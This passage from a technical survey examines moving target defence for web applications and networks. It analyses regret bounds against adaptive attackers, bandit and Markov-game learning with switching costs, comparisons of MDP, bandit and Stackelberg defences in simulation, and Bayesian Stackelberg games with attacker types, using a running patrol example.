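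Low external regret still limits the defender's losses. In the patrol example, for any mix of attacks, keeping the guard at the better of the two posts would have lost at most 20/7 (about 2.86) per night. A defender whose external regret grows more slowly than $T$ therefore loses no more than that per night in the long run, which matches the maximin guarantee. But the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) patrol, which loses only 1 per night, has an external regret of 1 per night, because a guard always at target 2 would have stopped every attack that occurred. A defender who tries to eliminate external regret will therefore abandon the SSE patrol.

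### An attacker who punishes the first move forever

Bose and colleagues adopt policy regret for moving target defence. They adapt a theorem of Arora and colleagues to prove that, for any defence with at least two configurations, some attacker makes the policy regret grow in proportion to the number of periods.

The proof constructs the attacker. Score each period from 0 to 1, where 1 means no loss, and pick a configuration $y$ that the defender chooses first with probability $p$. If the site starts with $y$, the attacker reduces the defender's reward to 0 in every later period, whatever the site runs. If the site starts with anything else, the attacker never does any harm. Over $T+1$ periods:

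1. A site that runs some other configuration throughout earns $T+1$.
2. The actual defender earns at most 1 in the first period. After that, it earns nothing with probability $p$ and at most $T$ otherwise, so its expected total is at most $1+(1-p)T$. Switching costs can only lower this.
3. The policy regret is therefore at least $(T+1)-(1+(1-p)T)=pT$.

With $n$ configurations, the defender's most likely first move has a probability $p$ of at least $1/n$. If the attacker punishes that move, the regret is at least $T/n$, which is $T/4$ for the web application. A defender who follows a deterministic MDP policy from a known starting point has $p=1$ and loses everything after the first period. Later learning doesn't help, because the mistake is irreversible. Ignoring switching costs, external regret is zero, because no other choice in any later period would have changed that period's result.

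This attacker has to remember the first move forever, be able to hit every configuration, and hold back completely if the site started with something else. A thief or a vandal would attack in both cases, so no ordinary goal explains the behaviour. An attacker who maximises a payoff against the defender's current policy would have no reason to care about the first move.

The theorem shows that for any given defence, some adaptive attacker causes linear regret, so no single defence works against every attacker. It doesn't imply that every adaptive attacker causes linear regret. Nor is it a reason to prefer MDPs to Stackelberg games, because it applies to any rule for choosing configurations, including one calculated from assumed attacker payoffs. However, a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs, rather than assuming them, could rule out the attacker used in the theorem.

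Arora and colleagues also describe a less artificial attacker, who has a copy of the defender's software. The software is EXP3, a standard learning algorithm that gives each option a probability based on its past results. The attacker runs the same calculations and sets the loss from each configuration equal to EXP3's probability of choosing it. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing all configurations equally often, so with four configurations it loses about a quarter of a point per period indefinitely. If the site always kept the same configuration, the attacker's copy of EXP3 would record repeated losses for that configuration and gradually stop choosing it, so the attacks would fade.

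### What is possible against a limited memory

Both of these attackers use the entire history. An attacker may instead react only to the last $m$ configurations before the current one. The attacker in the MySQL example has $m=10$. A switching cost has the same form with $m=1$, since it depends on the current configuration and the previous one.

Arora and colleagues show how to turn an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret against such attackers. The defender runs each chosen configuration for a block of $\tau$ periods and gives the algorithm only the average loss for the block. If the algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$ and $\tau>m$, the policy regret is at most

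$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, multiplied by $\tau$ because every mistake lasts a whole block. The second comes from the first $m$ periods of each block, when the attacker is still reacting to the previous block. The last covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. If $R(J)$ is $\sqrt J$, $m$ is 1 and $T$ is a million, blocks of 100 periods make the first two terms each equal to 10,000, which is $T^{2/3}$.

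The regret per period therefore falls towards zero, but slowly. For EXP3 with four configurations and $m=1$, the leading term of the guarantee is about $6.8\,T^{2/3}$, where the largest possible loss in a period is 1. This works out to 0.68 per period after 1,000 periods, which guarantees very little, and 0.07 after a million. A site that could switch configurations every hour would take 114 years to reach a million periods. If the attacker remembers ten periods, the leading term is five and a half times as large.

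No algorithm can improve much on the $T^{2/3}$ rate when switching is costly. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding et al., 2013) proves this for bandit problems, in which the decision-maker sees only the result of the option it chose. In the paper's construction, the losses of all the options drift up and down together, and one option is always slightly better than the rest. A defender that stays with one configuration can't tell whether a low loss means a good configuration or a quiet period. To find out, it has to switch back and forth, incurring the switching cost each time. With $k$ configurations and a cost of $c$ per switch, the unavoidable regret grows as $(ck)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

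If the defender could see the loss each configuration would have incurred, regret would grow only as $\sqrt T$, even with switching costs. A company might estimate some of these losses by replaying recorded attacks against copies of its site that run the other configurations.

Dekel and colleagues note that their problem is also a deterministic MDP whose state is the previous action. The web application's MDP has the same form, so the $T^{2/3}$ limit applies there too if the attack losses can change arbitrarily from period to period. Gan (2026) settles the remaining logarithmic factor for oblivious attackers in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, showing that the best possible regret grows as $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$ for a fixed number of configurations. Simple blocks don't achieve this rate. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to losses observed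 just before and after a switch, when the general level of attacks has had little time to drift.

These results qualify the claim in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) that bandit algorithms lose their theoretical guarantees once switching has a cost. The paper adds that all algorithms have linear policy regret against an adaptive attacker, so regret guarantees cannot distinguish between them. The first claim is right for standard algorithms that ignore switching costs. Dekel and colleagues prove that an attacker can force EXP3 to switch in a share of periods that shrinks at most logarithmically, which makes the switching costs nearly proportional to $T$. It is also true that no algorithm has a sublinear guarantee against every attacker with unlimited memory, the kind the paper assumes. But against attackers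 that are oblivious or have a short memory, the block method has a guarantee that EXP3 on its own lacks, and switching costs slow learning without preventing it.

Even so, these guarantees only compare the defender with the best static configuration. Against the observant attacker in the patrol example, a defender who stays at the best static post loses 4 a night. A defender could have no policy regret by this standard and still lose that much, which is more than the 2.86 lost with the maximin patrol and four times as much as with the SSE patrol. A static benchmark is therefore weak for moving target defence, which is meant to do better than a static configuration.

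### What accurate estimates guarantee

Bose and colleagues also prove a positive result about their own algorithm, which plans from estimated attacks. Suppose the estimated reward for every switch is within $e$ of the true expected reward. A first-period error of $e$, a second-period error of $\gamma e$ and so on add up to at most

$$e+\gamma e+\gamma^2 e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The defender's estimate of the best achievable value is therefore wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, or $10e$ at a discount factor of 0.9. The policy the defender chooses can fall short of the best one by up to twice that, or $20e$, because the defender may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of a better one.

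In the web application with 90% unknown attackers, once the counts match their long-run averages, the largest error is about 24, for Python with MySQL. The result allows an error of up to 240 in the value, but the actual error for a site starting on PHP with MySQL is 94, because the best plan has an estimated cost of 204 and a true cost of 110. The chosen policy is still optimal, so it has no shortfall.

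The guarantee is useful only if $e$ is small, and nothing in the algorithm ensures that it is. In the patrol example, the same estimator predicted a loss of 10 from guarding target 2, when the true loss was 1. With $e=9$, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 180, but even the worst possible patrol has a total discounted loss of only 100. The proof also assumes that the attacks don't change abruptly between recalculations of the policy.

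A more basic limitation is the benchmark. Let $V^{\pi'}_{\pi}$ again be the value of policy $\pi'$ against the attacks that policy $\pi$ brings about. The positive result bounds the first of these differences, while a defender who wants the best commitment needs to know the second:

$$\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\pi}-V^{\pi}_{\pi},\qquad\qquad \max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\pi'}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}.$$

In the first expression, the attacker keeps responding to $\pi$ while the defender considers alternatives. This expression is a discounted version of external regret, and it is zero whenever $\pi$ is performatively stable.

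The site that always runs PostgreSQL draws heavy attacks. Its MDP records the current configuration but not the last ten, so it treats the heavy attacks as permanent. Even with perfect estimates, the MDP's optimal policy is to stay, because switching to MySQL would raise the loss from 8 to 9 per period. The first difference is therefore zero. But the total discounted loss is 80, compared with 30 for a site that had committed to MySQL and drew light attacks. Even switching now would reduce the total to about 55, because the attacker would move to light attacks after five periods.

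The negative theorem and the positive result can therefore both apply to the same attacker. Once the attacker starts punishing the first move, every configuration earns nothing, and a defender who has noticed this has perfect estimates. The defender's shortfall by the positive result's measure is then zero, but its policy regret still grows by 1 every period.

### Learning in Markov games

Researchers measure a defender against better commitments than a static configuration by using Markov games that repeat in episodes of $H$ steps. The benchmark is the best policy from some set rather than the best single action.

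Even external regret can be hard to control in this setting. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that if the defender sees only the attacker's actions, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been about $2^H$ of them, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With 30 steps, that is over a billion episodes. An attacker who remembers the earlier steps of an episode can make the game behave like a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and some POMDPs take exponentially long to learn. If the attacker reveals its whole policy after each episode, regret against policies that depend only on the current state and step grows as the square root of the number of episodes, but real attackers are unlikely to reveal their policies.

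For policy regret, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, add restrictions on the attacker until learning becomes possible. With $S$ states, $A$ defender actions and $T$ episodes, they find:

| Attacker | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least proportional to $T$ |
| Limited memory | At least of order $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ in the worst case |
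| Limited memory and a fixed rule for responding | At least of order $\min\{T,A^{HS}\}$ in the worst case |
| Limited memory and a fixed, consistent rule | At most of order $\sqrt T$, for a given game |

Even if the attacker follows a fixed rule, the defender may have to try every policy, because the attacker's response to one policy may reveal nothing about its response to a slightly different one. With four states, four actions and ten steps, there are $4^{40}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{24}$. If the attacker is also consistent, it responds in the same way at a given state and step whenever the defender's behaviour there is the same, so the defender can learn about each state and step separately.

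An attacker who best-responds to the defender's current policy follows a fixed rule with a short memory, so the policy-regret benchmark is the value of the best Stackelberg commitment. The positive result of Bose and colleagues does not make a comparison with this benchmark. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leader can still be unable to achieve it when they know nothing about the followers' payoffs and see only their best responses.

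Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent. That is true in the web application, where the attacker can't influence the next state. It can fail when attacks have later consequences, as in Vorobeychik and Singh's counterexample, where a threat in one state changes a rational attacker's behaviour in another. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also prove their main theorems only for deterministic policies, although they say the method extends to other policy sets. In the patrol example, the defender would have to include mixed strategies in the policy set to get near the SSE.

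*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to games in which neither side sees the full state, and gives cyber defence as one motivation. The defender keeps each policy for many episodes, but changes it early if the results don't fit the defender's model. It discards data from the first few episodes of each policy, while the attacker is still adjusting. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate, even against an attacker who never reacts. Regret grows more slowly than the $T^{2/3}$ rate for bandits with switching costs because the game and the attacker's rule stay the same over time, so old data remain useful.

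The theorem assumes that the attacker's response changes smoothly with the defender's policy. This excludes the observant attacker in the patrol example, but the theorem would cover an attacker who shifted gradually between the targets.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, note that an early move can affect play long after an opponent with limited memory has forgotten it. Even if each side remembers only the last round, the opponent reacts to the move, the player reacts to that reaction, and the effect continues. They therefore define a regret whose benchmark can also react to the history and change over time. In the worst case, this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. They prove that slower growth requires limits on both sides' memory and on how much the benchmark varies.

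One example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each copy the other's last move can cooperate indefinitely and earn 0.6 per round. Cheating always yields more in the current round, so external regret counts every round of cooperation as a mistake. Players who eliminate external regret end up cheating each other and earn 0.2 per round.

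## Simulations comparing decision-process, bandit and game-theoretic defences

Regret bounds describe performance against a worst-case attacker, which a real site may never face. Three sets of simulations test the methods against more ordinary attackers. All three use the web application with four configurations, and the later sets include methods from the earlier ones.

### A Stackelberg learner and a learner that ignores strategy

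Sengupta and Kambhampati built a simulator from the 2017 game and its three types of attacker. One attacker arrives each period, knows the defender's switching probabilities and best-responds to them. The defender uses BSS-Q, a program that learns the long-run value of each switch and attack to both sides and recomputes a Stackelberg strategy after every move. They ran six trials and compared it with three other defences:

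- Uniform random switching chooses each configuration with probability 1/4.
- S-OPT is the Stackelberg strategy that Sengupta and colleagues calculated in 2017 from both players' payoffs. It picks one of the two PostgreSQL configurations with equal probability, whatever the site is running now. In the 2017 game it loses 3.25 per period to attacks, compared with 5 for uniform switching, on a scale where the worst attack costs 10.
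- B-EXP-Q learns from the defender's own rewards and treats the attacker as part of the environment.

BSS-Q beat uniform random switching from all four starting configurations, and it beat S-OPT from both configurations that S-OPT uses. It did better than B-EXP-Q from two configurations and about as well from the other two. From one configuration, B-EXP-Q earned lower rewards than uniform random switching because it repeatedly switched to whichever option had recently done well.

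In a variant where expensive switches could fail, BSS-Q beat the single-agent learner from three of the four configurations. In a separate test on placing intrusion detectors in a cloud network, it beat uniform switching and the single-agent learner in at least one of three states.

These results support modelling the attacker's reaction, but they come from favourable conditions. BSS-Q trained on the attackers' true rewards and then faced the same attackers, whereas a real defender would have to train against guessed payoffs. Guessing would also have been easy in these simulations, because the paper's supplement sets the attacker's reward equal to the impact score, which also measures the defender's loss.

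Sengupta and Kambhampati report that BSS-Q's reward came close to zero, the maximum, from the two configurations that S-OPT uses, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 game. Attackers can't influence which configuration comes next, so a policy that depends on the current configuration can reduce the loss from switching, but it can't reduce the attack loss below 3.25 if attackers best-respond. The rewards may be on a different scale, or the simulated attackers may not always have best-responded.

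### A bandit method that sees only its own losses

*Moving Target Defense under Uncertainty for Web Applications* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2022) introduced FPL-MTD, a bandit method that needs no information about attackers or vulnerabilities. The method estimates the average reward from each configuration. Every period, it subtracts a small random amount and the cost of switching to that configuration from each estimate, then runs the configuration with the highest remaining value. In 0.7% of periods it picks a configuration at random instead. Because the defender sees only the reward from the configuration it ran, rewards from rarely chosen configurations count for more. The reward from a configuration that had a one-in-five chance of being chosen counts five times. The method estimates this weight by repeating its random choice until the same configuration comes up and counting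 the tries.

FPL-MTD's program compares a one-off switching cost with the saving from a single period. In the earlier example with 90% unknown attackers, switching would save 71 per period but cost 100, so FPL-MTD would stay on PHP with MySQL even with perfect estimates, unless the random element made it switch. Its estimates are also averages over the whole history. If the attackers change after 330 periods, the new attacks make up only 23% of the average 100 periods later.

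In the full 2023 paper, Viswanathan and colleagues added FPL-MaxMin, which is given each configuration's vulnerabilities and the probability of each attacker type, and observes every attack. It learns the damage from each vulnerability and tends to choose the configuration with the best worst-case outcome. Neither method uses the attacker's payoffs.

They tested both against S-OPT and BSS-Q, which were given the attacker's payoffs. The attackers chose in six different ways, such as best-responding to the defender's past frequencies or attacking at random. No defence was clearly best on the web application with four configurations after ten runs of 1,000 periods. S-OPT did poorly because it switched about 500 times, as often as it would with a fresh fifty-fifty draw every period. On the 2017 figures, such a draw adds 1 per period in switching costs to the 3.25 from attacks. A defender could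 have avoided some of this cost while still using the attacker's payoffs, by making the probabilities depend on the current configuration.

In the larger test, which used 20 artificial systems, each with 10 to 20 configurations and 500 to 800 vulnerabilities from the national database, FPL-MTD and FPL-MaxMin performed about as well as S-OPT, and slightly better in a few cases. Viswanathan and colleagues scored each defence by its improvement over uniform random switching. Against best-responding attackers, FPL-MTD's improvement was 116% greater than that of an earlier reinforcement learning method, 72% greater than that of S-Exp3 (which runs EXP3 in blocks), and 412% greater than that of a bandit algorithm that ignores switching costs when choosing a configuration. In the 2022 version, the figures were 71%, 72% and 430%.

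Both defences that knew the attackers' payoffs had handicaps, which weakens the evidence that a defender with no knowledge of attackers can match an informed one. S-OPT ignores the current configuration. BSS-Q takes it into account, but had only 50 training episodes of ten periods each, because every period required solving a hard optimisation problem. With 15 configurations there are 225 possible switches, so 500 periods allow about two tries of each, against attackers with many possible attacks. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute BSS-Q's weak results to slow convergence.

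The defenders' choice of configuration also made little difference in the artificial systems. Each vulnerability had a 1% chance of being absent from any given configuration, so between 82% and 90% of vulnerabilities existed in every configuration of a system. An attacker with a high-scoring attack on one of these vulnerabilities succeeds whichever configuration the defender chooses, so the defender can reduce only the losses from switching. Much of the measured improvement over uniform switching therefore probably came from switching less. This would also explain why a defence that switched at random, but favoured configurations with fewer past attacks, scored about the same as uniform switching.

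Viswanathan and colleagues found the same pattern on systems where they drew the attacker's payoffs independently of the defender's losses. Knowing the payoffs should help most on such systems, but each vulnerability was still present in any configuration with probability 95%, so an attacker would usually have had a strong attack that worked against every configuration.

The best-responding attacker was weaker than its name suggests, because it looked only at how often the defender had used each configuration, so it could not notice a pattern. In the patrol example, suppose the guard follows a fixed rota and is at target 1 on just over one night in four. This attacker would see the same frequencies as under the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) patrol and keep hitting target 2, and the defender would lose about 1 a night. An attacker who worked out the rota would hit the unguarded target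 every night, and the defender would lose about 8.5 a night.

### The MDP method against the bandit

Bose and colleagues compared their MDP method, which plans from estimated attacks, with FPL-MTD, uniform random switching and an epsilon-greedy rule. The epsilon-greedy rule uses the configuration with the best estimate in four periods out of five and a random one otherwise. Each test had ten runs of 1,000 periods.

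In the web application, the attackers start as 50% mainstream hackers, 35% database hackers and 15% unknown. The mix changes to 10%, 0% and 90% between periods 330 and 660, then changes back. In a second test, attackers estimate the defender's policy from what they have seen and choose the attack that would do the most harm.

The network setting has two servers, which the defender can take offline at a cost of 50 each. Attacks launched from the same server succeed 50–60% of the time and attacks from the other server 20–30%, with losses of 60 to 70. In the middle third, an unknown attacker who can do 100 of damage to the first server takes over. Bose and colleagues ran a most-harmful-attack test here too. The table shows how much higher the MDP method's average reward was than each rival's:

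| Test | FPL-MTD | Epsilon-greedy | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, changing attackers | 13% | 34% | 56% |
| Web, most harmful attacks | 15% | 20% | 52% |
| Network, changing attackers | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Network, most harmful attacks | 26% | 12% | 26% |

The MDP method did best in every comparison. In the web application, it switched to Python with PostgreSQL when the unknown attackers arrived, while the other methods' rewards dropped sharply. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the MDP method's foresight, since the other methods avoid a switch with a high switching cost even when later rewards would soon make up for it. The other methods fell further behind as the weight on switching costs rose from 0 to 1, which fits that explanation. FPL-MTD's long averages probably slowed it down as well. In the last network test, it did no better than uniform random switching.

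Bose and colleagues describe their rivals as using a similar amount of prior information, but the methods did not have equal information:

| Defence | Known in advance | Observed during play | Uses attacker's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-OPT | Both players' payoffs, type probabilities, switching costs | Nothing | Yes |
| BSS-Q | Possible attacks, type probabilities | Both players' rewards, in a simulator | Yes |
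| B-EXP-Q | Type probabilities | Own rewards | No |
| FPL-MaxMin | Vulnerabilities, type probabilities, switching costs | Own rewards, attacker's type, attack used | No |
| FPL-MTD | Switching costs | Own rewards | No |
| MDP method | Success rates and losses of known types, switching costs | Successful attacks, attacker's type | No |

FPL-MTD had none of the MDP method's information about attacker types, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from planning ahead and how much from better information. FPL-MaxMin would have been a closer match. Epsilon-greedy was at a different disadvantage because it never stopped experimenting. Even if it had identified Python with PostgreSQL as best from the start, its random choices would have added about 15 per period in switching costs.

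Bose and colleagues tested only defences that do not use the attacker's payoffs, which excludes S-OPT and BSS-Q. Their results show that one such defence can beat others of the same kind, but not how it compares with a Stackelberg defence.

### Percentages of a reward that includes 200

Every reward in these tests includes the constant $M=200$, which the defender receives whatever happens. If a rival loses $L_0$ per period to attacks and switching, and the MDP method loses $L_1$, the two ways of expressing the improvement are

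$$\text{rise in reward}=\frac{L_0-L_1}{200-L_0},\qquad \text{fall in loss}=\frac{L_0-L_1}{L_0}.$$

The rise in reward is the smaller of the two percentages if the rival loses less than 100 per period, and the larger if it loses more.

The tables of costs and success rates allow a rough estimate of the losses in the first web test. If the attacker mix is the same in every configuration, uniform random switching loses 36.9 per period to attacks and 42.5 to switching. Its average reward is then 120.6. If the published percentages refer to runs with full switching costs, the other figures follow:

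| Defence | Average reward | Average loss | MDP method's rise in reward | MDP method's fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP method | 188 | 12 | | |
| FPL-MTD | 166 | 34 | 13% | 64% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 140 | 60 | 34% | 80% |
| Uniform random | 121 | 79 | 56% | 85% |

On this estimate, the 13% increase in reward means cutting the bandit's losses by almost two-thirds. If the constant had been 1,000, the same reduction in losses would have raised the reward by only 2%.

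Comparing rewards can also make an improvement look larger than it is. When Bose and colleagues tripled the switching costs, uniform switching earned less than 30 per period and the other methods earned more than 100. A rise in reward from 30 to 100 is a 233% increase, but the corresponding fall in loss, from 170 to 100, is only 41%.

### One configuration that is nearly always best

The MDP method, with an estimated reward of 188, appears to have done about as well as a site that ran Python with PostgreSQL throughout. Under the same assumptions as above, that site would lose 16.6 per period to the original attackers and 1.0 per period while the unknown attackers dominated, an average of 11.5. Its reward would be 188.5, 56% more than with uniform switching.

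The reason is visible in the expected loss from each type of attacker, which is the success rate multiplied by the damage:

| Configuration | Mainstream hacker | Database hacker | Unknown | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL | 19.5 | 30.1 | 78 | 78 |
| Python, MySQL | 13.8 | 30.1 | 70 | 70 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | 23.8 | 32.5 | 87 | 87 |
| Python, PostgreSQL | 10.4 | 32.5 | 0 | 32.5 |

Whatever the mix of attackers, staying on Python with PostgreSQL loses at most 2.4 per period more than the best alternative. A defender who knew this table would therefore have little need to know which attackers were coming or what they wanted. The methods in the simulation didn't know the last attacker's figures. The test therefore measures how quickly they find the safe configuration and whether they will accept a loss to reach it, and the MDP method did well on both.

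The test provides much less evidence about whether attackers can exploit a predictable policy. An attacker who knows that the site will run Python with PostgreSQL can cause an expected loss of 32.5 by sending a database hacker. If the defender instead runs that configuration about 55% of the time and Python with MySQL about 45%, the worst-case loss falls to 31.4, the lowest that any mix of the two can achieve. This saves only 1.1 per period. Drawing a configuration afresh every period would trigger a switch almost half the time, which at 50 per switch would add about 25 per period to the loss. In the patrol example, by contrast, randomising cuts the worst-case loss from 4 to 2.86 even if the defender knows nothing about the attacker's goals.

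Even the test with the most harmful attacks can't reveal the weakness. When the attacker could send any of the three types every period, a site that stayed on Python with PostgreSQL would earn 70% more than uniform switching, while the MDP method earned 52% more. Switching probably harmed the defender more than being predictable would have.

That test also provides little evidence about unknown payoffs, because its attackers always choose the most harmful attack, as if they gained whatever the defender loses from attacks. A defender who made the zero-sum assumption that Bose and colleagues reject would have predicted these attackers' goals correctly.

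The network test has a similar structure. Bose and colleagues note that the best response to the unknown attacker is to keep the first server offline. Viswanathan and colleagues saw the problem in the small web data, where two configurations were much better than the other two. They warn that when one configuration is much better, the others are wasted, and suggest that a defender with a limited repair budget should fix vulnerabilities in the worst configuration first.

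### An experiment that could settle the comparison

A fair test needs a system in which a predictable defence loses much more than an unpredictable one. Suppose one attack works only on MySQL and another only on PostgreSQL, and each causes a loss of 60. A site that always uses the same database loses 60 per period to an attacker who knows which one it is. A site that picks its database at random each period loses an average of 30 to attacks. If each switch causes a loss of 50, as switches between databases do in the web application, the random site loses another 25, for a total of 55, so switching helps little. If each switch causes a loss of 20, the random site loses 40 in total, while a defence that settles on one database loses 60.

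The attacker's payoffs should also differ from the defender's losses, as in the patrol example, because otherwise a defender can infer them. The simulations would then compare the MDP method with FPL-MaxMin, a maximin defence, and a fully trained BSS-Q with the attacker's true payoffs. BSS-Q should also run with payoffs that are wrong by various amounts. A 5% error was enough to make the SSE patrol much worse than maximin, so a comparison using only correct payoffs would overstate how well the Stackelberg approach performs.

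The simulations should test each defence against both attackers who never adapt and an attacker trained to beat it. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) show how to train such an attacker in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*. In their game, an attacker probes ten servers, which the defender can wipe and restore. They hold the defender's strategy fixed, train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning, and add the resulting strategy to the attacker's options. They then do the same for the defender, and repeat until neither side improves. This took about four rounds of training for each player and six hours in total. They warn that a defence trained against a single opponent tends to fit that opponent too closely. For the MDP method, the attacker would have to train against the whole algorithm, including how it updates its estimates, because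 a frozen policy would not adapt.

Results should list attack losses and switching costs separately, with no constant added. Readers could then distinguish a defence that reduces attack losses from one that only reduces switching costs.

Follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly studied one type of defence rather than comparing types. In *Adaptive moving target defense in web applications and networks using factored MDP*, Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2025) again test their approach in web and network settings. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* presents a reinforcement learning defence for a defender who doesn't know how vulnerabilities arrive or how quickly staff can fix them. Cheng and colleagues propose a game-theoretic strategy that can at best match the SSE but takes much less computation.

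*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses an MDP to model the attacker's decisions rather than, as is usual, the defender's. The defender chooses which points of a network to protect, and the attacker sees the choice and solves the MDP to find the route most likely to reach a target undetected. Unlike the web tests, the model includes an attacker who observes the defence, but it assumes the attacker's goal from the start.

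Electricity grids may be a better place to run the experiment. Grid operators can make false data easier to detect by slightly changing the electrical properties of power lines. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) points out that many different changes can give similar security at similar cost, and trains a generative model to propose a range of them. Unlike the owner of the four-configuration web application, a grid operator can then vary the defence without using a much worse option.

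## Using a prior over attacker types

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs may still have some idea of what they could be. *Optimal Policy Determination Using Repeated Stackelberg Games With Unknown Player Preferences* (Marecki, Segal and Tesauro, 2013) gives the example of an airport fuel depot that the defender values at $10 million. An attacker who doesn't know that the depot is empty might value it at $20 million. A defender who isn't sure whether the attacker knows this could describe two possible attackers, one who wants the depot and one who doesn't, and give each a probability.

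The economist John Harsanyi introduced this method in the 1960s. It turns a game with unknown payoffs into one in which the attacker's type is first drawn at random from a list, and each type has known payoffs. The defender doesn't see the type drawn but knows each type's probability, and these probabilities form the prior.

In the general version, the list of types and the prior are common knowledge. This may be necessary because an attacker who can't see the patrol has to predict it, and the patrol depends on how likely the defender thinks the other types are. If the attacker can see the probabilities the defender commits to, each type needs to know only those probabilities and its own payoffs. Only the defender needs to know the list, every type's payoffs, and the prior.

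This second version is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. If type $\theta$ has probability $P(\theta)$ and best responses $BR_\theta(x)$, the defender solves

$$\max_x\ \sum_\theta P(\theta)\max_{a\in BR_\theta(x)}u_D(x,a).$$

The inner maximum again breaks ties in the defender's favour.

### Two types in the patrol example

Let type A be the attacker from the earlier sections, who gains 2 from target 1 and 6 from target 2. Type B has the opposite tastes and gains 6 from target 1 and 2 from target 2. If the guard is at target 1 with probability $p$, type B expects $6(1-p)$ from target 1 and $2p$ from target 2, so it hits target 1 until $p$ reaches 3/4. Type A switches at 1/4, as before. If $w$ is the probability of type A, the defender's expected loss is:

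| Probability of guarding target 1 | Type A hits | Type B hits | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Target 1 | Target 1 | $10(1-p)$ |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | Target 2 | Target 1 | $4wp+10(1-w)(1-p)$ |
| Above 3/4 | Target 2 | Target 2 | $4p$ |

The best patrol is always in the middle row. If $w$ is above 5/7, the loss in that row rises with $p$, so the defender should guard target 1 with probability 1/4. If $w$ is below 5/7, the loss falls as $p$ rises, so the defender should guard target 1 with probability 3/4. For example, if type A has probability 0.9, the defender chooses 1/4 and expects to lose 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.65. If the types are equally likely, the defender chooses 3/4 and expects to lose 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.75.

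The maximin patrol needs no prior and loses 2.86 per night against either type. Using a prior of 0.9 reduces that loss by 1.21, but a prior of 0.5 reduces it by only 0.11, and a prior of exactly 5/7 doesn't reduce it.

A defender who relies on the 0.9 prior and meets type B loses 7.5. The prior can be quite inaccurate, though, without changing which patrol is best on average, because that depends only on whether the true probability of type A is above or below 5/7. If type A's true share of attackers is 0.75 rather than 0.9, the defender loses an average of 2.63 instead of the expected 1.65, but no other patrol would do better. If the true share is 0.6, the defender loses an average of 3.6, compared with 2.8 under the best patrol.

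Errors in the payoffs are as dangerous with two types as with one. If type A's gain from target 1 is 2.5 instead of 2, type A prefers target 1 when the guard is there a quarter of the time. Both types then hit target 1, and the defender loses 7.5 whatever the prior.

### Why many types are hard to handle

With one attacker type, the defender solves one linear program for each attack. With several types, the defender solves one for each combination of attacks, because changing the patrol to influence one type can also change what the others do. The patrol example has four combinations, but no patrol produces the one in which type A hits target 1 and type B hits target 2.

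Each additional attacker type multiplies the number of combinations. The three types attacking the web application have 269, 48 and 34 possible attacks, which makes 439,008 combinations. Marecki and colleagues note that finding the best commitment is NP-hard.

Solvers can often avoid going through all the combinations by using a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each attacker type has a variable for each attack it could use, equal to 1 if the type chooses that attack and 0 otherwise. Sengupta and Kambhampati report that this takes less than a second for the web application.

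### A Markov game with attacker types

Sengupta and Kambhampati extend the model to many periods with a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. Each state has its own prior over types, and each type has its own payoffs and transition probabilities. A new attacker arrives every period, so the defender learns nothing from a past attack about who will come next.

BSS-Q, the algorithm from their simulations, keeps a table of long-run values for the defender and another for each attacker type. An entry $Q(s,d,a)$ estimates what a player will get in total if the defender plays $d$ and the attacker plays $a$ in state $s$. The defender begins with a uniformly random strategy and trains in episodes:

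1. Pick a starting state $s$.
2. Draw an attacker type $i$ from the prior for that state.
3. Draw the defender's action $d$ from the current mixed strategy, and let the attacker play its current best response $a$. With a small probability, which falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the web application, choose at random instead.
4. Send both actions to a simulator, which returns a reward for each player, $r_D$ and $r_i$, and the next state $s'$.
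5. Move the defender's estimate part of the way towards the new result:

$$Q_{D,i}(s,d,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_{D,i}(s,d,a)+\alpha\,[\,r_D+\gamma V_D(s')\,].$$

6. Update the attacker's table in the same way, with $r_i$ and $V_i(s')$.
7. Treat the tables for state $s$ as the payoffs of a one-period Bayesian Stackelberg game and solve it. The solution gives the defender's new strategy, every type's new response, and the new values $V_D(s)$ and $V_i(s)$.
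8. Continue from the next state until the episode ends.

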